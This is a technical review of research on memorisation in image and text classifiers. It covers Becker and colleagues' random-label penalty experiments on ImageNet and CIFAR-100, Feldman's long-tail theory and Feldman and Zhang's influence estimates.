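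They conclude that the penalty has a beneficial effect similar to that of label smoothing and a separate harmful effect, which outweighs the benefit when the penalty is strong. They do not identify the cause of the harm. Their description of this experiment does not mention augmentation, so it is unclear whether label smoothing would also explain the gain that remained in the augmented runs.

Becker and Risse take these results as evidence that the penalty does not help by reducing memorisation. But label smoothing also reduces memorisation. If both methods helped for that reason, a network that already had the best amount of smoothing might gain nothing more from the penalty, and the results would look much the same.

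Other experiments on label smoothing make this explanation less likely. Müller and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and saw tighter clusters in all three networks, but accuracy hardly changed (86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10, 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and 80.9% both times on ImageNet). Kudo found no significant gain on the CIFAR-10 pictures with digits, possibly because the training settings suited networks without smoothing. Discarding details of individual pictures is therefore not enough to raise accuracy reliably, and the 4-point gain probably has some other cause as well.

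### What a fair test needs

A fair test must compare the best network trained with the penalty to the best one trained without it. The penalty changes the effective learning rate, so the learning rate needs to be tuned separately for each value of λ and for the network without the penalty. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends that, in experiments generally, a baseline ideally get as much tuning as the new method. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of a competition between training algorithms, concludes that meaningful comparisons must account for tuning on each task.

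For a fair comparison, the network without the penalty should also use well-tuned label smoothing, which is easier to use than 100 extra heads. In Becker and Risse's experiment, adding the penalty to the best smoothing only lowered accuracy.

Tuning can show whether the penalty is useful, but not whether a gain comes from reduced memorisation. Testing the cause requires a control run with the same side effects as the penalty but no effect on memorisation. Becker and colleagues later ran one by reshuffling the random labels on every pass over the data, so that the heads had nothing to memorise. If the penalty raises accuracy and the control does not, reduced memorisation is a more plausible cause.

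Researchers also have to check that memorisation fell. A feature extractor could learn features that defeat the particular heads it trained against but still contain the information those heads were meant to detect. To test for this, researchers can freeze the feature extractor after training and train a new head on its features. They also need heads at other layers, because the network might memorise earlier instead. Becker and Risse measured memorisation only at the last layer during the penalty runs and acknowledge that they would have missed such a shift. In the 2026 follow-up, a penalty at the last layer of a different network did move some memorisation to earlier layers.

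The 2024 penalty runs also all used one type of network and one dataset, CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class. A dataset with many more images could produce a different result, but the design is hard to test on ImageNet because it needs a separate head for each of the 1,000 classes. The follow-up used a single random-label head instead.

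## Why did the same kind of penalty help on ImageNet and hurt on CIFAR-100?

In 2026, Becker and colleagues redesigned the penalty on memorisation and tested it on two datasets. It raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet but lowered it on CIFAR-100. They argue that the difference comes from the amount of training data, because a network that cannot memorise learns what a class really looks like when it has many pictures of that class, but picks up accidental similarities between the pictures when it has few. Some of their experiments fit this explanation, but others cast doubt on whether the ImageNet gain came from reduced memorisation.

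### What changed in the method

Becker and colleagues used a single random-label head for all classes. The 2024 design had one head per class, which would have needed 100 million outputs for ImageNet with 100,000 random labels. Becker and colleagues used that many labels on ImageNet and 10,000 on CIFAR-100, where Becker and Risse had mostly used ten.

The number of random labels is large because the head is a single layer whose size grows with that number, and a head that is too small understates memorisation. On CIFAR-100, random-label accuracy first fell as the number of labels rose, because more labels are harder to guess, and then climbed towards 100% as the head grew. With 1,024 random labels, the head could predict them only on small subsets of CIFAR-100, but a larger head could predict random labels on the whole dataset.

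The penalty is also new. Let q be the probability that the head gives to a picture's own random label. Then

penalty = −log(1 − q)

This is 4.6 when q is 0.99, 0.7 when q is 0.5, and almost 0 when the head is guessing. The paper omits the minus sign from the formula but describes a larger penalty for confident correct predictions, which requires the sign. As before, the penalty changes only the feature extractor, and λ sets its strength.

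Unlike the reversed random-label loss, this penalty cannot fall below 0, and unlike the 2024 penalty, it contains no class loss.

To check that the head measures a network's capacity to memorise, Becker and colleagues trained WideResNets of several widths on CIFAR-100 in two ways. In one, the network learned the real classes and only the head learned random labels. In the other, the whole network learned random labels, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Across the widths, the two random-label accuracies had a correlation of 0.93, so the head's accuracy is a good guide to how much a network can memorise.

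### Opposite results on two datasets

The model trained on ImageNet was ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that cuts each picture into square patches and passes them through 12 layers in which the patches exchange information. Without the penalty, training and test accuracy began to diverge after about 20 passes over the data. Random-label accuracy started to rise slightly earlier and ended near 70%. The model trained on CIFAR-100 was the same WideResNet-16-4 as in 2024.

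| | ViT-B/32 on ImageNet | WideResNet-16-4 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures per class | about 1,280 | 500 |
| Pictures per random label | about 13 | 5 |
| Passes over the data | 90 | 200 |
| Other regularisers | flipped pictures, weight decay | none |
| Training accuracy without the penalty | about 93% | almost 100% |
| Random-label accuracy without the penalty | about 70% | almost 100% |
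| Training accuracy with the penalty | fell | stayed above 99.9% |
| Test accuracy with the penalty | rose from 67.0% to 68.5% | fell |

On both datasets, a strong enough penalty reduced random-label accuracy to chance. Test accuracy on ImageNet peaked at λ = 10,000. Because Becker and colleagues chose that value by test accuracy, the 1.5-point gain is slightly overstated. On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy.

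The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 experiments used different networks as well as different datasets. To separate these effects, they also trained a smaller vision transformer, ViT-S/4, on CIFAR-100. As with the WideResNet, training accuracy held steady and test accuracy fell, so the type of network does not explain the difference.

Data augmentation might explain part of the difference. The ImageNet runs used flipped pictures, while the WideResNet runs on CIFAR-100 used no augmentation. In the 2024 experiments, the older penalty raised test accuracy at the best learning rate only with augmented training pictures.

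### Did the ImageNet gain come from less memorisation?

Becker and colleagues repeated the ImageNet runs with random labels that they reshuffled on every pass, to look for side effects of the penalty such as a change in the scale of the features. Test accuracy did not rise at any penalty strength and fell at the highest ones. They conclude that the gain with fixed labels came from reduced memorisation.

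The control is weaker than it looks, because the size of the penalty depends on q. With reshuffled labels, q stays near 0.00001, so at λ = 10,000 the penalty adds only about 0.1 to the loss for each picture. With fixed labels, a picture with q = 0.5 adds almost 7,000. The control therefore shows that the gain doesn't come from attaching a head and a very small penalty, but it gives little evidence about the side effects of a large one.

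To check whether the details of individual pictures were gone and not just hidden from the original head, they trained a fresh head on the frozen features, using the same random labels. It got 14.65% of the labels right, compared with about 70% without the penalty, so most of the reduction was real. (The paper gives λ as 10⁻⁴ here, probably a slip for 10⁴, the best strength elsewhere.) But 14.65% is far above the 0.001% expected from guessing, and it means the fresh head could still label about 188,000 training pictures correctly.

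They also ran a membership inference attack, in which a second network predicts from a classifier's outputs whether a picture was in the classifier's training set. The attack was right 64.27% of the time without the penalty and 62.27% with it. Guessing would be right half the time, so the penalty removed about a seventh of the attack's advantage over guessing.

With 100,000 random labels, about 13 ImageNet pictures share each label, which makes it harder for a single head to isolate what is specific to one picture. Becker and colleagues therefore attached up to 20 heads, each with its own random assignment of labels, and averaged their penalties. Ten heads raised test accuracy by a further 0.7 points, to 69.2%. The number of heads made no difference to random-label accuracy or training accuracy, so this gain came without any measured fall in memorisation. Giving every picture its own label,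 which takes a head with 1,281,167 outputs, produced much the same results as 100,000 labels.

### How memorisation moved to earlier layers

To find out where the ViT memorises, Becker and colleagues attached a separate head after each of its 12 layers. Without the penalty, random-label accuracy was close to 0 after the first layer and rose with depth.

Early layers still contain at least as much information about individual pictures as later ones. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so a detail that is missing after layer 1 cannot reappear after layer 12. The heads are simple and can use only information that a single layer can extract. Random-label accuracy after a given layer therefore shows how easily a head can extract information about individual pictures at that point.

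Penalising only the last layer quickly lowered random-label accuracy in that layer. Accuracy also fell in layers 10 and 11, but rose in layers 2 to 6. The paper's explanation is that the network converts details of individual pictures into information about the class earlier than before. By the last layer, the head can no longer detect those details, but the network has already used them.

They tested this by also training a class head on each layer, which predicts the real class from that layer's features. Under the penalty, the class heads on earlier layers became more accurate on both training and test pictures. On test pictures, the heads on layers 10 and 11 became more accurate than the one on layer 12. The network was therefore sorting pictures into classes in earlier layers, as the explanation predicts.

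Other research has also found memorisation before the last layer. Maini (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, reset individual layers of trained image classifiers to earlier states and retrained layers on correctly labelled pictures only. Most layers were unnecessary for the memorised examples, and those that mattered were generally not the last ones. Memorisation often depended on about five neurons or channels spread through the network, and a penalty on the final features does not act on these directly.

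#### Penalising one middle layer, or every layer

When Becker and colleagues penalised only layer 8, random-label accuracy fell almost to 0 at that layer but recovered within the next few layers. Since the later layers get all their information through layer 8, the details of individual pictures must have passed through it in a form that its head could not decode.

Test accuracy still rose about as much as it did with a penalty on the last layer. This does not fit well with the idea that the gain came from removing memorisation from the final features, because here a head could still identify many pictures from those features.

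Penalising all 12 layers at once prevented memorisation from moving between layers. Even a modest penalty lowered random-label accuracy at every layer, but test accuracy did not improve. If memorisation were what limited test accuracy, suppressing it in every layer should have helped at least as much as suppressing it in one.

Becker and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the intervention is too harsh, because early layers may need details of individual pictures to compute useful features, even if the network never uses those details to memorise. The other is that some memorisation survived inside the layers, where the heads could not detect it. Each ViT layer has an attention step, which exchanges information between patches, and two fully connected steps. Becker and colleagues attached extra heads after each step and found that some random labels were still readable in the last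 four layers, after the attention step and after the first fully connected step.

The first explanation implies that the penalty also damages something other than memorisation. If so, a fall in test accuracy under the penalty, including on CIFAR-100, may not be caused by reduced memorisation. The second explanation accounts for the missing gain only if the remaining memorisation was large enough to affect test accuracy.

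### Duplicates in the CIFAR-100 test set

CIFAR-100 rewards memorisation because some of its test pictures are near-copies of training pictures. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used a network's features to find the nearest training picture for each test picture, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found that 891 of the 10,000 test pictures had a duplicate in the training set. Most of these pairs came from the same camera shot with different processing, such as a colour shift or a slightly different crop. A 110-layer ResNet misclassified only 2.9% of the duplicated test pictures, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set.

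A network that remembers a training picture can label its duplicate in the test set without learning anything general about the class. Suppressing memorisation could therefore lower measured accuracy without making the network any worse on new pictures. For the ResNet of Barz and Denzler, the error rate on test pictures without duplicates works out at about 28%. If its error rate on the duplicates rose to the same level, overall test accuracy would fall by a little over 2 percentage points.

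Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates in the CIFAR-100 test set with new pictures from the same source to make ciFAIR-100. The error rates of six well-known networks were 2.73 points higher on average on the new test set, and the networks' ranking did not change. Becker and colleagues report that the penalty lowered accuracy less on ciFAIR-100 than on CIFAR-100, and conclude that duplicates explain at least part of the drop. (They refer to training accuracy, but the two versions share a training set, so they must mean test accuracy.) The penalty still lowered accuracy somewhat on ciFAIR-100.

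### Plentiful and sparse data

Becker and colleagues propose that the rest of the difference comes from how well the training set covers each class. A network that cannot memorise has to find features that many pictures of a class share, instead of attaching the label to features that only one picture has.

If a class has many varied pictures, the features they share are likely to be the ones that define it. The network may fail to fit a few odd or mislabelled pictures, so training accuracy falls, but it labels new pictures better. This would explain why the penalty helped on ImageNet.

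When a class has few pictures, they may share features by accident. Suppose a training set contains only ten pictures of otters, all taken on a riverbank. A network that has to rely on what the ten have in common may learn to detect mud, a spurious feature that goes with the label in the training data but not in general. It would still fit all ten training pictures but misclassify an otter in a swimming pool. A network that had memorised the pictures one by one might have recognised the new otter by its resemblance to one of them. This would explain why training accuracy held on CIFAR-100 while test accuracy fell.

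They tested the explanation in three ways on ImageNet: with smaller training sets, with wrong labels and with unequal classes.

#### Smaller training sets

Becker and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ImageNet, keeping the rest of the setup the same. The penalty improved test accuracy only when the network had a large part of the dataset. Without the penalty, random-label accuracy, which measures memorisation, was higher on the smaller sets, so the penalty should have helped most there if memorisation were always harmful.

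This is their best evidence, because the network, the kind of image and the number of classes stay the same. The subsets range from about 64 images per class to about 640 at half of ImageNet, a range that includes CIFAR-100's 500. But the explanation predicts that the penalty will do harm when data are scarce, and they report only that it brought no improvement.

With fewer pictures and the same number of passes over them, the network also takes fewer training steps. A head of fixed size predicts random labels more easily when there are fewer of them, as the test with 1,024 random labels showed. Some of the rise in random-label accuracy on the small subsets may therefore come from the head rather than the network.

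#### Wrong labels

They also assigned random labels to up to 40% of the training pictures. Memorising wrong labels can't help a network classify new pictures, so the penalty should raise test accuracy, and it did so substantially. With 10% wrong labels, training accuracy on the mislabelled pictures fell as the penalty grew, while accuracy on the correctly labelled ones stayed high. Test accuracy was highest at λ = 100,000, ten times the best strength for clean labels.

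This is the clearest case of a penalty on memorisation helping, but it does not favour the sampling explanation over its rivals, because the view that memorisation is always harmful also predicts it. The benefit is not specific to this penalty either, since Becker and colleagues saw similar improvements from established regularisers in the same setting. Weight decay could bring both random-label accuracy and training accuracy on the wrong labels close to 0.

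#### Unequal classes

*Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) introduced ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet whose classes have between 5 and 1,280 training pictures each. According to *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020), the training set has 115,846 pictures. The 391 largest classes hold 89,293 of them, an average of 228 each, while the 136 smallest hold 1,643, an average of 12. The test set has 50 pictures of every class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

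Becker and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-LT for 300 epochs, with and without the penalty, and plotted test accuracy against the number of training pictures in each class. With the penalty, the network no longer learned classes with fewer than 80 training pictures. Among larger classes, it did better on some and worse on others.

The result agrees with Feldman and Zhang's warning that techniques which limit memorisation will harm under-represented groups most. It is weaker evidence for the role of spurious features. A network trained on classes of unequal size can lower its loss most by fitting the common ones, so a strong regulariser may stop it from fitting rare classes whatever features it uses. The penalty strength, λ = 100,000, was also ten times the value that worked best on the full ImageNet.

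#### What remains a hypothesis

The experiments support the claim that the amount of data matters, because with the same network on the same kind of picture, the penalty helped only when data were plentiful. The reason is less certain, since none of the experiments identifies which features a network relies on under the penalty. The explanation based on spurious features therefore remains a conjecture. An experiment could test it directly by adding a spurious cue, such as a coloured mark on most pictures of a class, and measuring whether the penalty makes the network rely on that cue more.

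It is also unclear what counts as "enough" data. The cut-off of 80 pictures applies to one network at one penalty strength, and the penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 500 pictures per class. The number of pictures per class may also be the wrong measure. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) computed memorisation scores for the same ten CIFAR-100 classes while training on 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes. The scores rose with the number of classes, although the number of pictures per class stayed the same.

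### Text classification

Becker and colleagues also tried the penalty on text. They trained RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model pretrained on a large body of other text, to sort questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic. Without the penalty, random-label accuracy peaked at layer 7 and then declined, whereas in the ViT it kept rising with depth. Penalising the last layer lowered random-label accuracy at every layer, so memorisation did not move to other layers as it had in the ViT. Test accuracy did not improve.

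They take this as a sign that memorisation may help on this task. The sampling explanation would then require Yahoo! Answers to be sparse, which is awkward because the standard version has 140,000 training questions for each of ten topics. The penalty may not have helped because RoBERTa started from features learned on far more text, which left less to correct.

A penalty on one layer can have different effects on different tasks. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, trained four 12-layer language models on 12 text-classification tasks with wrong labels on 15% of the training examples. They then replaced or retrained groups of layers and counted how many of the memorised wrong labels the model lost. In most cases, changing any single layer undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks they examined most closely, they had to change 7 to 10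 layers to remove it completely. Which layers mattered most depended on the task, and deeper layers mattered more where the model generalised better.

### Two measures that disagree

All these experiments use random-label accuracy to judge whether memorisation fell. Using the memorisation score instead would not always lead to the same conclusion. On CIFAR-100, Becker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between the two measures, so one accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. Their distributions also differ, with most memorisation scores lying near 0 or 1 and random-label accuracy forming a single bell-shaped hump.

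Imprecise memorisation scores are an unlikely cause. Feldman and Zhang estimated the scores twice with separate sets of networks and got almost the same results, and other network designs gave similar ones. Kozal and colleagues compared the same kind of estimate with exact leave-one-out scores for 150 CIFAR-100 pictures and found a correlation of 0.76. The estimates do miss memorisation of duplicated pictures. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) suggests that this is because the thousands of networks behind the estimates did not train long enough to memorise everything. However, there are too few duplicates to explain a correlation so close to 0.

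An experiment by Feldman and Zhang gives a better explanation. They trained a ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100 and kept its features. They then trained 4,000 new last layers on those features, each on a random 70% of the pictures, and computed memorisation scores from these layers. Only 38 pictures scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network each time. The features of a memorised picture already lay close to those of other pictures in its class, so a new last layer could label it correctly without having trained on it.

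By the last layer, the features of an Iron Throne image look like those of any other chair, and the network has already memorised its label in earlier layers. A random-label head on the last layer does not detect this, so its accuracy is a good measure of how much a network can memorise but doesn't reliably indicate which labels it had to memorise.

On CIFAR-100, the penalty reduced random-label accuracy to chance but raised the average memorisation score. That score equals the generalisation gap in expectation, and the gap grew because test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed near 100%. By this score the network memorised more, so the main CIFAR-100 result is not a clean example of a network that memorised less and generalised worse.

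On ImageNet, random-label accuracy and the gap both fell. The two measures are also consistent for wrong labels, because the memorisation score of a mislabelled picture is close to the training accuracy on it, and the penalty lowered both that accuracy and random-label accuracy.

Becker and colleagues interpret the low correlation as support for their view that less memorisation and better generalisation are not directly linked. This assumes that random-label accuracy is the true measure of memorisation. Someone who prefers the memorisation score could conclude instead that the penalty often failed to reduce memorisation, and that its effects on test accuracy are little evidence of what would happen if it had succeeded.

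## Why can memorising rare samples raise test accuracy?

On the long-tailed version of ImageNet, Becker and colleagues' penalty stopped the network from learning the rarest classes. Feldman's long-tail theory gives a reason to expect this, and to expect a similar failure on rare kinds of pictures within common classes, where no label marks them as rare. According to the theory, one rare training picture is often all the information a network has about a group of similar pictures, so if it does not memorise that picture's label, it will misclassify the rest of the group.

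### Rare kinds of picture within a class

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, groups of similar samples with the same label. Pictures of birds, for example, differ in species, angle and setting. Some subpopulations have thousands of training pictures, while many have one or none. Subpopulations may not match categories people would name, because they depend on which pictures the learning algorithm treats as similar. The data are long-tailed when rare subpopulations together make up a large share of the data.

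A singleton is the only training sample from its subpopulation. Suppose a picture of the Iron Throne is the only one showing that kind of chair among 50,000 training pictures. If such chairs make up 1 in 50,000 pictures overall, memorising the label should raise test accuracy by about 0.002 percentage points, and thousands of such gains add up. If they make up 1 in 2.5 billion, the picture is an outlier and memorising its label gains practically nothing. The training set contains one such picture in both cases, so the network has no information that distinguishes them.

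In one of Feldman's examples, half of the data comes from 25,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000. The other half comes from 1.25 billion subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 2.5 billion. A training set of 50,000 samples will contain about 9,200 singletons from the more common subpopulations and about 25,000 outliers from the rarer ones. Memorising the singletons gives the right answer for 18% of new samples, and memorising the outliers gives it for about 0.001%. A learner that knew the frequencies would ignore the outliers. Since no learner knows them, the best policy is to memorise all 34,200 samples.

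In the theory, memorising outliers does not reduce test accuracy because memorising an outlier affects predictions only for its own subpopulation. In a real network, memorising one picture might also change predictions for unrelated pictures.

### What one unfitted singleton costs

Feldman's basic model has N subpopulations, each represented by a single point that can occur many times. Each subpopulation gets a frequency at random from a list, and scaling then makes the frequencies add up to 1. The labels come from a separate random draw, so they contain no information about frequency. The theorem covers every learning algorithm A:

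error of A ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × E[number of singletons that A gets wrong]

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here n is the number of training samples and α is the frequency of a subpopulation picked at random. The best possible error is the error of the best algorithm with the same training data, so it can be well above 0.

τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training set, and its formula follows from Bayes' rule. A subpopulation with frequency α supplies exactly one of n samples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, because that sample can be in any of n positions and the other n − 1 must come from other subpopulations. Among subpopulations that appear once, each frequency α therefore has a weight proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, and τ₁ is the average of α under these weights.

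An algorithm that mislabels a singleton will also mislabel new data from that subpopulation, which adds τ₁ to its expected error. The full theorem has similar terms for samples that appear twice, three times and so on. The remaining error comes from subpopulations with no training samples, where the best option is to predict the most likely label. The best algorithm therefore fits every training sample, and it can do so without knowing the list of frequencies.

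The theorem holds for any list of frequencies, but ignoring singletons adds a lot of test error only if a substantial share of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman also proves the converse, that if no subpopulations have frequencies around 1/n, singletons are almost all outliers and ignoring them adds almost no test error.

### A worked example

In a Zipf distribution, a standard model of long-tailed data, the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i. Feldman takes N = 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 samples. Failing to fit a singleton then adds about τ₁ = 0.47/n to the test error, because a typical singleton's subpopulation accounts for about 1 in 106,000 new samples. Singletons make up about 17% of the training set, or 8,500 samples.

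An algorithm that got every singleton wrong would lose 0.17 × 0.47 = 0.080, or 8.0 percentage points. Feldman gives the loss as about 7 points with ten equally common classes, because an algorithm that has not learned a singleton's label still guesses it correctly one time in ten. This reduces the loss to 0.9 × 8.0 = 7.2 points. With two classes, half of the guesses are right, so the loss should be 4.0 points, and Feldman reports 4%.

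| | Ten classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible error | 15% | 8.5% |
| Extra error from guessing on every singleton | 7% | 4% |

The lowest possible error comes from subpopulations that are missing from the training set, because even the best algorithm can only guess their labels. They make up about 17% of the data, and a guess among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, so this error is 0.9 × 17% ≈ 15%.

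These figures describe a mathematical model. Nobody knows the subpopulation frequencies of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, so the 7 points are not an estimate for either dataset.

### From fitting to memorising

The theorem concerns fitting, which requires memorisation only if the network cannot infer the label from other samples. With ten equally likely classes, fitting a singleton takes a memorisation score of 0.9, as it does for random labels. Feldman calculates what happens when no score can exceed 0.5, with ten classes, unpredictable labels and a Zipf distribution:

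| Subpopulations | Training samples | Best possible error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Limiting memorisation lowers test accuracy more than twice as much when the dataset is a fifth of the size or has five times as many subpopulations. The same limit therefore harms a small group more than a large one in the same dataset.

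This partly matches Becker and colleagues' experiments, where the penalty raised test accuracy only when the network was trained on a large part of ImageNet. But limiting memorisation can never raise accuracy in the model with correct labels, so the 1.5-point gain on the full ImageNet must come from something the model leaves out, such as wrong labels or side effects of the penalty.

#### Why fitting one picture helps with others

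Real photographs almost never recur exactly, so memorising one is useful only if the network also gives the same answer for similar pictures. Feldman calls this effect coupling and treats the extra test error from not fitting a singleton as proportional to the coupling strength. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training sample, has full coupling if the subpopulations are far enough apart. Feldman proves that coupling is also strong for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions, and argues that neural networks probably have it too, because their last layers behave somewhat like both kinds of classifier.

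Training accuracy matters in the theory only because of coupling, meaning that fitting a picture usually involves learning something about its subpopulation. Without coupling, fitting has no connection with test accuracy. For example, changing any classifier's answers on only the training pictures would leave its accuracy on new pictures unchanged.

#### Wrong labels

When some labels are wrong, not fitting a singleton adds less test error. The added error is multiplied by the margin, which is the probability that the singleton's given label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. If a random label replaces the true one for 20% of samples, the margin is at least 0.8. A learner has no way to identify which singletons have wrong labels, so memorising all singletons works best.

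Feldman notes that memorising a mislabelled sample from a common subpopulation, by contrast, can be harmful. If a picture of an ordinary dog is labelled "chair", thousands of other dog pictures show that the label is wrong. This fits the clear gain that Becker and colleagues' penalty gave on ImageNet with wrong labels, since many of the mislabelled pictures must have been of common kinds.

### Which training pictures help which test pictures

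Feldman and Zhang tested two predictions of the theory that researchers can check without knowing the frequencies. Memorised samples should contribute more to test accuracy than random ones, and many of them should each help the network classify a few similar test pictures.

#### The estimator

To estimate memorisation scores without millions of training runs, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 ResNet50 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100 and used every network to estimate the score of every picture. Each picture was in the training set for about 2,800 networks and left out for about 1,200, and the difference in accuracy on it between the two groups estimates its score. For ImageNet they trained 2,000 networks. Their error bound implies that the score estimates have a standard deviation of at most about 0.035 on CIFAR-100 and 0.05 on ImageNet.

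The same networks show how much each training picture helps with each test picture. The influence of training picture i on test picture j is

infl(i, j) = Pr[right on j, when i was in the subset] − Pr[right on j, when i was not]

A memorisation score is the special case in which j is the training picture itself.

#### Removing memorised pictures from ImageNet

About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Retraining without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by about 2.6. Feldman and Zhang suggest that random pictures contribute less because most are easy, and a network can do without any one of them.

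Removing the memorised pictures lowered test accuracy more than removing ordinary ones, although classical intuition suggests that a network is better off without samples it learns by rote. The difference of 0.8 points is modest, but the memorised pictures include mislabelled ones and outliers, which should contribute little or nothing.

#### Pairs of similar pictures

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of a training and a test picture from the same class, where the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test picture:

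| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test pictures in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test pictures with only one such training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the test pictures depended on a single training picture, as the theory predicts for singletons. MNIST has few pairs because its digits vary little and each class has many samples. Chance affects which pairs pass the 0.15 threshold, but two separate sets of 2,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100 gave 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, with about 82% in common.

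They also retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training pictures in these pairs, which number at most 1,015, or 2% of the training set. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test pictures in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Almost all the benefit of the memorised pictures was therefore on the few test pictures each was paired with, rather than on the rest of the class.

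The 2.54 points probably overstate the benefit, because Feldman and Zhang chose the training pictures by their effect on the same test set. On a fresh test set, some of those pictures would have no close match. The ImageNet comparison avoids this problem because its pictures were selected by memorisation score alone.

#### Near-duplicates

Some of the train-test pairs result from how the datasets were collected. According to Feldman and Zhang, influences above 0.4 almost always come from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which are common in CIFAR-100.

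Near-duplicates could account for a sizeable part of the CIFAR-100 result. Fewer than 20% of the influences found were above 0.4. If a fifth of the CIFAR-100 pairs were near-duplicates with an average influence of 0.5, they would account for about 1 of the 2.5 points.

The remaining pairs still support the theory. In most of them, the two pictures look very similar but do not come from the same set of photographs. Feldman and Zhang published the scores, the pairs and a viewer, so readers can judge the similarity themselves.

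### Removing memorised sentences

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three language tasks: judging whether a film review is positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. They used DistilBERT, a six-layer language model already trained on other text, and trained only its last two layers and the output layer.

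Their memorisation score needs only one trained model. It estimates how much the model's probability for a sample's correct label would fall if that sample counted slightly less in training. The score is approximate, but on CIFAR-10 it reproduced the pattern that Feldman and Zhang found by retraining models.

The memorised reviews were atypical. In the most memorised tenth of negative reviews, 35.8% of phrases were positive, compared with 23.2% in all negative reviews and 14.9% in the least memorised tenth. One of the most memorised reviews begins by praising a film's premise and ends by condemning its clichés.

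On all three tasks, test accuracy fell more when Zheng and Jiang removed the most memorised samples than when they removed random ones. For film reviews, removing the most memorised 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The test set has 1,821 sentences, so the difference is about 13 sentences, averaged over five training runs. The effect is in the same direction as the one on images, but it is small.

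### Keeping the samples but blocking memorisation

The removal experiments differ from a penalty on memorisation because deleting a picture takes away everything the network could learn from it, including features that other pictures share. A network that trains on the picture but cannot memorise its label might still learn those features. Comparing with random removal controls for the amount of data, but not for this difference.

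The theory concerns training samples that the network does not fit, so a direct test would keep those samples in the training set and block their memorisation. The ImageNet-LT experiment did this for whole classes, though a strong penalty may do other damage. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) did it for individual images in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*.

One experiment trained networks to add up three symbols in a picture. Most symbols were handwritten digits, but ten came from Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets. Each of the ten stood for a number from 0 to 9 and appeared once in the training set, next to two digits. A network that can recognise digits can infer the new symbol's value. For example, if 3, 4 and an unknown symbol add up to 12, the symbol stands for 5. Each test picture contained two of the ten symbols, a combination that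 never appeared in training.

Zhou and colleagues compared networks trained without weight decay, which memorised the rare symbols, with networks trained with strong weight decay:

| How the network combines the three images | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, weight decay of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a number for each image and adds them | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on the features of each image | 0.17 | 1.55 |
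| Two-layer network on the features of each image | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the three images from the first layer on | 22.97 | 23.65 |

In the first three designs, weight decay raised the test loss by a factor of 5 to 16, although the rare samples stayed in the training set. The fourth design did badly with or without weight decay, so memorising the symbols helped only networks that could reuse them in new combinations.

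They also prove a version of this for linear models whose samples each contain a few features, with most samples containing at most one rare feature. The common features appear often enough for the model to learn their effects, so it can infer the rare feature's effect from the rest of the label. The expected error on a new combination of t features, each seen once in training, is at most about σ²t, where σ² is the variance of the label noise.

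Two details limit what the experiment shows about blocking memorisation. The test pictures used the same ten Omniglot images as the training set, so the networks had to recognise images they had seen, not new drawings of the same characters. Weight decay also probably did more than prevent memorisation of the rare symbols. In the first design, it raised the training loss from 0.0004 to 0.0245. If the loss is squared error, guessing the average value for the ten symbols would add only about 0.003 to the loss over the 32,000 training samples, so the fit on ordinary digits must have worsened too.

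### Why more accurate networks can memorise less

The more accurate of two networks often memorises less, as Lukasik and colleagues found with ResNets of 44 and 110 layers. Such comparisons can seem to contradict the long-tail theory.

The average memorisation score equals the gap between training and test accuracy. Networks that fit every training label all have 100% training accuracy, so among them average memorisation and test accuracy have a correlation of −1, whether memorisation helps, hurts or does nothing.

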